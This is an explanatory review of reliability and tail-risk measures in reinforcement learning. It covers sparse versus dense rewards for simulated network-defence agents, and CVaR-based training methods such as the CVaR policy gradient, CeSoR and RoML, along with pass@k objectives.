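Bates and colleagues take their reliability measures from *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Two of these measures use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Measure | What it calculates | What the spread or tail is taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion across time (DT) | Interquartile range of the changes in reward between successive evaluations | Points in time within a training run, then averaged over runs |
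| Dispersion across runs (DR) | Interquartile range of average reward | Training runs, each of which produces one agent |
| Risk across fixed-policy rollouts (RF) | CVaR, the average over the worst 5% | Test episodes of a finished agent |

DT uses changes in reward so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) shows why such instability matters. The standard learning method tested there reached the highest possible score on a pendulum-balancing task, but a near-perfect agent could become very bad by the next evaluation. These drops make the quality of the finished agent depend on when training happens to stop, and smoothed learning curves hide them.

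Chan and colleagues found that an algorithm can perform well without being reliable, and can be reliable in one way but not another. In simulated robot-control tasks with 30 training runs per algorithm, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance. SAC was more reliable than TD3 during training, but both methods produced agents that were relatively unreliable after training.

Chan and colleagues also propose applying CVaR to the final performance of the training runs, which shows how badly the worst agents perform after training. Bates and colleagues don't report this measure, which matters for their results.

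### Good averages in Yawning Titan, with a few failed training runs

The table gives results for PPO agents with decoys, averaged over all network sizes and turn orders.

| Reward | Average score | Worst 5% of episodes | DT × 1,000 | Normalised DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| SN | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| SPN | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| DN | 6.29 | 6.60 | 2.33 | 0.12 |
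| CDN | 6.21 | 6.52 | 2.45 | 0.31 |

SPN, which rewards a fully clean network and penalises a fully lost one, had the best average and tail scores. Agents trained on the dense rewards had about three times as many compromised machines.

DT was more than ten times as large for the dense rewards as for the sparse ones, but some of this difference may be due to the rewards' different scales. In a network of 50 machines, DN has a range 50 times as wide as SP's. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing by the range of performance to correct for such differences, but Bates and colleagues' formula for DT doesn't. With DQN, the dense rewards' DT was only about six to eight times that of SP and SPN.

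SN agents trained almost as steadily as SPN agents but had the worst average score. Once they had learned to keep at least one machine, their reward stayed close to zero however many others they lost. Low DT is therefore useful only if the agent has also learned to defend the network.

The normalised DR is harder to interpret. For each training run, the team subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, then takes the interquartile range. If the mean and standard deviation come from the same 25 runs, making all the differences between runs ten times larger would leave the result unchanged. If 24 agents were identical and one failed completely, the interquartile range would be zero. A count of the runs that produced an optimal agent is more informative. For networks of 50 machines with decoys, the counts and average scores were:

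| Reward | Attacker first: score (optimal runs) | Defender first: score (optimal runs) | Random order: average score | Random order: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 0.90 (25 of 25) | 1.36 (23 of 25) | 26.98 | 0.94 |
| SN | 22.84 (0 of 25) | 24.33 (0 of 25) | 33.10 | 27.00 |
| SPN | 0.90 (25 of 25) | 0.81 (24 of 25) | 18.04 | 0.94 |
| DN | 12.53 (0 of 25) | 8.42 (0 of 25) | 32.39 | 27.67 |
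| CDN | 10.05 (0 of 25) | 6.71 (0 of 25) | 31.44 | 27.34 |

When the defender moved first, 23 of the 25 SP agents had a perfect score of 0. The average across all 25 was 1.36, so the other two must have averaged 17 compromised machines. SPN's single non-optimal agent must have averaged about 20.

The published tail scores barely reflect these failures. Two agents account for 8% of SP's test episodes, so the worst 5% of all episodes would have an average score of at least 17. But SP's tail score for this turn order, averaged over the five network sizes, is 0.28, so the score for the 50-machine network can be at most about 1.4. The team must have calculated the tail separately for each agent and then averaged over agents. This measures how much a typical agent varies between episodes, but not the risk of training a bad agent.

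The dense rewards might still do worse than the sparse ones in their worst training runs. DN didn't produce a single optimal agent in this setting, but the published averages don't show how bad its worst agent was. With 25 runs, the worst 5% is little more than one agent. Even SP's perfect record when the attacker moved first is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%.

Failures were common in the random order. If failed agents lost about 32 machines and the others about one, roughly 14 of the 25 SPN runs and 21 of the SP runs failed. The sparse rewards still have a practical advantage, because a user who can test all 25 agents could keep a good one. Even the best dense-reward agent had about 27 compromised machines.

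### Did the dense rewards teach the wrong behaviour?

When the attacker moved first, the DN agents did badly even by their own reward, because they had not learned how to maximise it. Bates and colleagues warn that dense rewards can bias agents towards inferior strategies, but that does not explain this result. SP agents restored a machine in every step, which left the network clean at the end of each one. The same behaviour would have earned a DN agent a reward of 0, the best possible, but the DN agents averaged −493.

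The learning method may be partly responsible. Bates and colleagues added different constants to the SP reward. In theory, this doesn't change which behaviour is best, but with PPO it initially had a large effect. PPO learns both how to act and how much future reward to expect, and the standard software limits the combined size of the two updates. When expected rewards are far from zero, errors in predicting them can make up most of the combined update, so the limit leaves only a small update to how the agent acts.

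The team gave each update its own limit and tuned some other settings. With ten machines, no decoys and the defender moving first, optimal SP runs rose from 10 of 25 to all 25. But with decoys and a random order, SP's average score worsened from 0.99 to 2.69. The main experiments used default settings, so making these changes there could have affected the comparison between rewards.

Dense rewards can be much larger than sparse ones, so the shared limit may have held them back too, but the team didn't test DN or CDN with the new settings. DQN's results suggest that the learning method matters. When the attacker moved first, DN's average score was 4.13 with PPO but 1.31 with DQN, while SP scored 0.90 with both. But the method can't explain the whole difference between DN and SP, because with DQN in the random order DN scored 9.30 and SP only 1.42.

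The sign of the reward seems to matter less than its density. On ten machines with the attacker moving first, agents that received +1 for each clean machine did about as badly as DN agents. SP agents did just as well when the team replaced their rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1.

### Sparse rewards need to be frequent enough

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards work well if they match the defender's goal and the agent receives them often during training. An earlier study by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, includes a test of the second condition. When the defender moves first and has no decoys, the attacker has the last move in each step. The network can then be clean at the end only if the attacker does nothing, so the agent can receive the SP reward in only about 10% of steps. The average scores for PPO were:

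| Machines | SP | SN | DN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 3.59 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 6.10 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 10.64 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 26.48 | 8.30 |

SP did better than DN on small networks but worse on those with 10 or more machines. Decoys let the defender keep the network clean even when the attacker moves last. With decoys, SP scored 0 on networks of up to 20 machines.

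How often rewards must occur for an agent to learn also depends on the learning method. With ten machines and no decoys, the tuned version of PPO solved the problem even though the rewards were just as rare. SPN solved it in all 25 runs with the default settings, so the added penalty may help too. The published SPN results for 50 machines contradict each other, since one table gives a score of 14.31 but another gives an average of only 1.11 over all five network sizes.

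SN has the opposite problem. As the agent improves, it loses the whole network less often, so it gets less information about how to improve. Bates and colleagues also note that each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so an SP agent starts close to a rewarded state, whereas agents in many other problems must explore for a long time before reaching their goal. They don't claim that sparse rewards are always better.

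Frequent, well-aligned rewards don't guarantee the best result. With DQN, in the setting with decoys where the defender moves first, the average and tail scores were 0.77 and 0.96 for DN, 1.25 and 2.06 for SPN, and 2.12 and 4.52 for SP.

### A better average but a worse tail in MiniCAGE

The sparse rewards' advantage largely disappeared in MiniCAGE, and the dense reward had the best tail score with both learning methods.

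| Reward | PPO: average | PPO: worst 5% | DQN: average | DQN: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 1.29 | 3.11 | 1.48 | 2.97 |
| SN | 2.77 | 3.64 | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| SPN | 1.35 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.85 |
| CDN | 1.41 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.32 |

With PPO, SP's average was 0.12 machines lower than CDN's, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. In the worst 5% of episodes, SP's score was about 1.1 machines higher. The dense reward's training was also less unstable here, with a DT about 1.5 times that of SP and SPN. These results don't fit the lay summary of *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, which describes the sparse positive reward as consistently lower-risk, with an advantage that grows with the simulation's size and realism.

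The agents also protected different parts of the network. The attacker mostly gained control of user machines in SP's episodes. In CDN's episodes, it gained control of enterprise machines much more often but almost never disrupted the operational server.

| Average per episode | SP | SN | SPN | CDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server disruptions | 0.28 | 4.93 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the server | 0.33 | 11.55 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
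| Privileged access to enterprise machines | 1.31 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to user machines | 20.64 | 1.07 | 22.16 | 4.20 |

Bates and colleagues consider SP's behaviour better aligned with network security, because user machines have the fewest privileges. An operator whose main concern is the server could reasonably prefer CDN. Penalising the most important event doesn't help much if the agent can't learn how to prevent it. SN penalised only server disruptions, yet its agents had the most of them.

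The agents' ranking on MiniCAGE's standard reward depends on whether they are compared by mean or median. CDN had the best mean, at −0.99 per step, compared with −1.01 for SPN and −1.37 for SP. But SPN and SP had better medians, at −0.96 and −0.97, compared with −1.09 for CDN. Bates and colleagues attribute the sparse rewards' worse tails to server disruptions, which carry a large penalty. They suggest that better-tuned training might prevent these disruptions, or that the best way to protect the server may be to keep the attacker occupied on enterprise machines, a strategy they consider unacceptable in practice.

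In MiniCAGE, SP agents used the restore action about 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for CDN agents, even though the SP reward didn't penalise it. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, SP agents restored machines more often than CDN agents did, in all 100 steps compared with 81.

### Attackers that do not adapt

All these results are for attackers with fixed strategies. In Yawning Titan, the attacker follows the same probabilities in every episode, and the SP agents' best responses were very simple. The agents restored a machine in every step when the attacker moved first, and placed decoys in over 99% of steps when the agents moved first. In MiniCAGE, the attacker uses partial knowledge of the network to take the shortest route to the server.

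The worst 5% of episodes therefore include bad luck against a familiar attacker, but none against an attacker that looks for the agent's weaknesses. Such an attacker could find a mistake that almost never occurs in 1,000 ordinary episodes and trigger it much more often. Searching for likely failures, as Uesato and colleagues did, would reveal more about that risk.

The team also tested agents under the same turn order they had trained on. The poor random-order results therefore come from agents trained on that order, and don't show how an agent trained on a fixed order would cope with a change. Changes to the network pose a similar problem. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, note that many defence agents would need retraining if the network's size or layout changed, as often happens in real networks.

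## Training an agent on its worst runs

In the bandit and network-defence experiments, the developers chose a reward for each round or step, and most of the learning methods maximized the average total reward. A developer concerned about rare failures could instead train on a tail measure such as CVaR. Several methods do this, but most penalize low reward rather than high regret, which can make an agent explore less.

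### Why a penalty per round is not enough

Raising the penalty for mistakes, the simplest idea, doesn't change which agent does better on average. Suppose a developer deducts c points for every pick of the worse arm in the opening example. Agent A picks it 100 times in every 1,000-round run and loses 100c points. Agent B picks it 50 times in 95% of runs and almost every time in the rest, so it loses about 97.5c points on average, which is less than A loses whatever the value of c.

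With any fixed bonus or penalty, the average total is the same whether mistakes are spread evenly over runs or concentrated in a few, because it depends only on how often each event happens overall. An exploration bonus, such as the extra point that Schmied and colleagues gave for trying a new arm, has the same limitation, although it may reduce failures by changing what the agent does.

A developer can encode a preference about whole runs by penalizing each mistake more as the run's regret grows. If a mistake raises the regret from r to r + 0.2, the penalty can be (r + 0.2)² − r². The penalties then add up to the square of the final regret, which is much lower on average for A than for B.

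The best choice under such an objective can depend on how the run has gone so far. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) points out that an agent may be unable to maximize CVaR if it sees only the current state, and that adding a function of the reward so far to the state is enough under certain conditions. A bandit prompt that lists how often each arm was picked and its average reward already gives enough information to compute the reward so far.

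### CVaR as a minimum

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that makes CVaR easier to optimize. For regret R and a tail share α, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_c\left\{c+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R-c,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The formula takes a threshold c, averages the regret in excess of c, and divides that average by α. The table shows the expression in braces for Agent B, whose regret is 10 in 95% of runs and 200 in the other 5%.

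| Threshold c | Worst 5% of runs | Worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 195 |
| 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 100 | 200 | 150 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 |

The minimum is 200 for the worst 5% and 105 for the worst 10%, which are B's CVaRs at those levels. For the worst 5%, any threshold from 10 to 200 gives the minimum, because exactly 5% of runs lie above it.

Once c is fixed, each run's score depends only on its own regret, so an ordinary learning method can minimize the average score. The developer can alternate between improving the agent and adjusting c. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) trains agents on an ordinary objective while keeping CVaR within a limit, using a CVaR estimate motivated by this approach.

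### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar and colleagues optimize CVaR directly. Their method adapts the policy gradient, a standard way to train an agent whose parameters θ determine the probability of each choice. Let G_i be the total reward of run i. One update works as follows:

1. Run the agent N times and sort the runs by total reward.
2. Set the threshold q̂ to the total in position αN from the bottom, rounded up.
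3. Discard all runs with totals above q̂.
4. For each remaining run, find the change in θ that would make its choices more likely, and multiply it by G_i − q̂.
5. Add up the results, divide by αN, and change θ in that direction.

In symbols, the update direction is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i\le\hat q}(G_i-\hat q)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{choices in run }i).$$

Since G_i − q̂ is never positive, the update makes the choices in bad runs less likely, most strongly for the worst runs.

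In an ordinary policy gradient, the developer can subtract any constant from the rewards without changing the expected update. When training on only the worst runs, the constant has to be the threshold, because changing the agent also changes which runs are in the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large if the developer uses the ordinary method without subtracting the threshold. For example, B's failed runs still earn about 400 points each. Without the subtraction, the update would make the choices in those runs more likely, because 400 is positive and the sum includes no successful runs to outweigh it.

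The method's main drawback is that it discards most of its data. With 64 runs and a 5% tail, the threshold is the fourth-lowest total. The run at the threshold has a weight of zero, which leaves three runs to learn from. To have about 64 runs in the tail, Chen and colleagues would have needed 1,280 runs and 64,000 choices by the language model in each training step, instead of 3,200 choices.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. Each update used the worst 5% of scores from 1,000 games. The agent had a lower average score than one trained the ordinary way, but a better average over its worst games. It learned to avoid deep gaps between columns, which can bring a high score when filled but make the stack dangerously tall. With a 1% tail and only 200 games per update, importance sampling made training more than twice as fast.

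### When the worst runs are all equally bad

The update also fails if all the runs in the tail have the same score. Suppose a developer trains B on regret, in batches of 64 runs. If one to three runs fail, the threshold is 10 and the update discourages the choices in the failed runs. If four or more fail, the threshold is 200, every failed run has a weight of zero, and the agent learns nothing from that batch. This happens in about 40% of batches. If B failed in 10% of runs, it would happen in 89% of batches, so B would learn from fewer batches if it failed more often.

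Training on payouts would give an update, but the differences between failed runs would come mostly from luck.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem blindness to success. They demonstrate it in a maze. The agent loses one point per step, up to a total of 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. In 20% of episodes, a guard blocks the short path and takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The long path is safe, so it gives better results in the worst 5% of episodes.

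With the standard CVaR method, the agent took the long path in up to half of the 400 episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. In most batches, all the worst episodes scored −32 because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the target, and the update was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that waiting rarely solves this. Suppose a share β of the agent's runs tie for the worst score, and β is larger than the tail share α. The chance of escaping within n updates is at most

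$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With 400 episodes per batch, a 5% tail and 25% of runs tied, the chance of escape is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape even less likely because they estimate the threshold more accurately.

Their remedy, CeSoR, starts by training on all the episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training, so the agent can learn from successes early on. It also draws more episodes with difficult conditions, such as a guard who demands a large payment, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. A fifth of the episodes still come from the original distribution, in case different conditions become difficult as the agent changes.

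In the maze, only the full method learned the long path. When the tail was narrowed without the extra difficult episodes, the agent took the short path because its early training was too close to ordinary training. When the agent trained on the extra difficult episodes without narrowing the tail, it still never learned from its successes.

The team also tested CeSoR on a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic car. In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's losses were 28% lower than those of the other methods. The standard CVaR method did worse than ordinary training even on this measure. In a third test, the agent had to rent enough servers to handle occasional surges in requests. The standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running all the time, while the CeSoR agent kept five and added more when needed.

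### Training on hard tasks

A bandit agent has to adapt to a new instance in each run. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) study agents that adapt to new tasks in this way, such as controlling a robot whose weight varies from task to task. They average the agent's reward on each task, then calculate CVaR, the mean of those averages over the worst tasks.

This objective would catch B's failures if they all fell on one instance in twenty, but it would miss them if they were spread evenly over instances, because each instance's average would hide them.

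Averaging by task makes training simpler because an agent can't change how often it faces each task, although it can change how often it has a bad run. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the developer can therefore subtract any constant in the policy gradient, not only the threshold. The developer can then use methods such as PPO, which subtract a learned prediction of the reward to reduce noise.

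Training only on the worst 5% of tasks in each batch still wastes most of the data. The team's solution, RoML, learns which tasks give low rewards, draws them more often and trains on the whole batch. The table shows average rewards on the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks, with VariBAD, an existing method for learning to adapt, as the baseline.

| Simulated robot and what varies | VariBAD | Only the worst tasks in each batch | RoML |
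|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 |
| Cheetah, mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 | Not reported | 1,378 |
| Ant, mass, head size and damping | 1,365 | Not reported | 1,368 |

RoML had a higher tail reward than its baseline in all 18 comparisons, though some differences were well within the variation between training runs. It also raised the average reward slightly in five of the comparisons, perhaps because harder tasks were more useful for learning.

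Training on only the worst tasks failed on every version of the cheetah, even with many more steps. The team suggests that this left too little data in each batch. The method also judged each task by a single trial, so it may have selected unlucky trials as well as hard tasks.

To use RoML, a developer must be able to choose the training tasks and know how often each kind should occur. RoML searches for hard tasks within a chosen family of distributions. If each distribution in that family has a single peak, RoML can't concentrate on two separate groups of hard tasks at once.

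### Penalizing differences between runs

Another approach keeps the average in the objective and subtracts a penalty for variation in total reward. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared nine such penalties in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*. They used mazes, a lunar lander and simulated robots, and added random rewards in certain places to see whether the agent learned to avoid those places.

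Variance was among the least reliable penalties. Its gradient contains the square of each run's total reward, so a few extreme runs can cause very large updates. Scaling down all the rewards doesn't fix this by itself, because it also changes the trade-off between mean and variance.

The most consistent penalties were CVaR deviation, which is the mean minus the average of the worst runs, and Gini deviation. On the lunar lander, agents trained with either one landed on the side without random rewards more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for agents trained with a standard-deviation penalty. The random rewards averaged zero in these tests, so agents gave up little reward by avoiding them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about cases where safety requires giving up a lot of reward.

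A penalty on variation can also be too strong. For regret, the equivalent of CVaR deviation is CVaR minus the mean, which is 180.5 for B and 0 for A. With a penalty weight of λ, B's score is 19.5 + 180.5λ, where lower is better. A scores 20 at any weight, so it scores better than B when λ is above about 0.003. At λ = 1, the score is CVaR. Above 1, B scores worse than an agent that settles on the bad arm in every run, because that agent's regret is always 200.

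The penalty must also apply to a run's total reward. Luo and colleagues note that some methods instead penalize the variance of individual rewards, which limits the variance of the total only indirectly. B's failed runs have the steadiest individual rewards, so such a penalty could favour those runs.

### Fear of low reward and fear of high regret

Whether tail training encourages exploration depends on what counts as a bad run. Suppose a run has 100 rounds and two arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The second always gives 0.8 in 10% of instances and always gives 0.2 in the rest, so trying it once reveals its reward for the whole run.

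| | Never try the second arm | Try it once, then pick the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 50 | 52.7 |
| Reward in the worst 5% of runs | 50 | 49.7 |
| Average regret | 3 | 0.27 |
| Regret in the worst 5% of runs | 30 | 0.3 |

An agent trained to maximize its lowest rewards should never try the second arm, because that arm is usually worse and trying it loses 0.3. If the agent is instead trained to minimize its highest regrets, it should always try the second arm, because its regret is highest when it misses an arm with a reward of 0.8.

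In this example, to maximize average reward, the agent should try the second arm if it has more than about a 1% chance of being better. To minimize regret in the worst 5% of runs, it should try the arm if the chance is more than 0.05%. To maximize reward in the worst 5%, it should try the arm only if the chance is more than about 95%.

Training an agent to avoid high regret doesn't always encourage it to explore. If trying a bad arm once lost 40 points, that try would cause the highest regret.

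The methods of Tamar and colleagues and both Greenberg teams train on low reward. Variability penalties are also based on reward, and an agent that never tries the second arm has no variability in reward. In the 2023 experiments, Greenberg and colleagues tested PAIRED, an existing method that uses regret to train robust agents. PAIRED did much worse than RoML, but they compared reward on the worst tasks, so the result doesn't show which method would have lower regret.

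A developer could use regret in the CVaR policy gradient by subtracting each instance's best possible reward from the run's total. In ordinary training, this would not change which policy is best, because it lowers every policy's average by the same amount. But in tail training, it changes which runs the agent learns from. Suppose one instance has arms with means of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has arms with means of 0.2 and 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds, a run that settles on the worse arm in the first instance earns about 500, while a perfect run in the second earns about 200. Ranking by reward puts the perfect run in the tail, but ranking by regret puts the failed run there, because its regret is about 400.

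The developer can do this only in a simulation, as with Chen and colleagues' reward based on the arms' true means. The experiments with CVaR training described here used games, mazes and simulated machines, not language models, so they don't show how often a language model trained this way would abandon the best arm.

Risk aversion can also affect how an agent values arms it knows little about. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) apply CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about its environment, so the agent values each action by averaging over the most pessimistic plausible models. They prove that this tends to underestimate an action's true value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

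For a single arm, this acts like the penalty on rarely picked arms in Galichet and colleagues' MARAB. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the agent starts with almost no prior information, using the worst 5% of plausible means lowers an arm's estimate by about 1.03 after four picks and 0.21 after a hundred. An agent that always picked the arm with the highest estimate would share MARAB's difficulty in correcting early mistakes. Wang and Zhou instead use algorithms that sample from the agent's beliefs, as Thompson sampling does, and prove that ordinary regret grows more slowly than the length of the run.

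### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Developers sometimes train language models on the opposite tail, by giving a group of attempts at a problem credit if at least one succeeds. If each of k attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is

$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For ten attempts, this factor is 6.3 when p is 5%, but about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ when p is 95%. Training to maximize pass@k therefore does almost nothing to remove the remaining failures of a model that already succeeds 95% of the time.

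The same idea gives a strange ranking on the two-armed bandit. Agent C in the table picks an arm at random at the start of each run and never switches.

| Agent | Average regret | Average regret of the best of ten runs | Average regret of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 19.5 | 10 | 200 |
| C | 100 | 0.2 | 200 |

C ranks first on the best of ten runs because at least one of the ten almost always starts with the better arm. Training on the best of several runs encourages variety between them, since another run helps only if it succeeds where the others fail. It doesn't train the agent to gather evidence and correct itself within a run.

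Giving credit only when all k attempts succeed reverses the incentive. The factor becomes kp^(k−1), which for ten attempts is 6.3 at a success rate of 95% and almost zero at 5%. This puts a lot of weight on removing the last failures, but a model that rarely succeeds would get almost no learning signal, much like the CVaR agent in the maze.

Pass@k suits problems where the user can check several answers and keep one that works, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A news site that runs ten headline experiments can't keep only the best one, because it has already lost clicks in the other nine.
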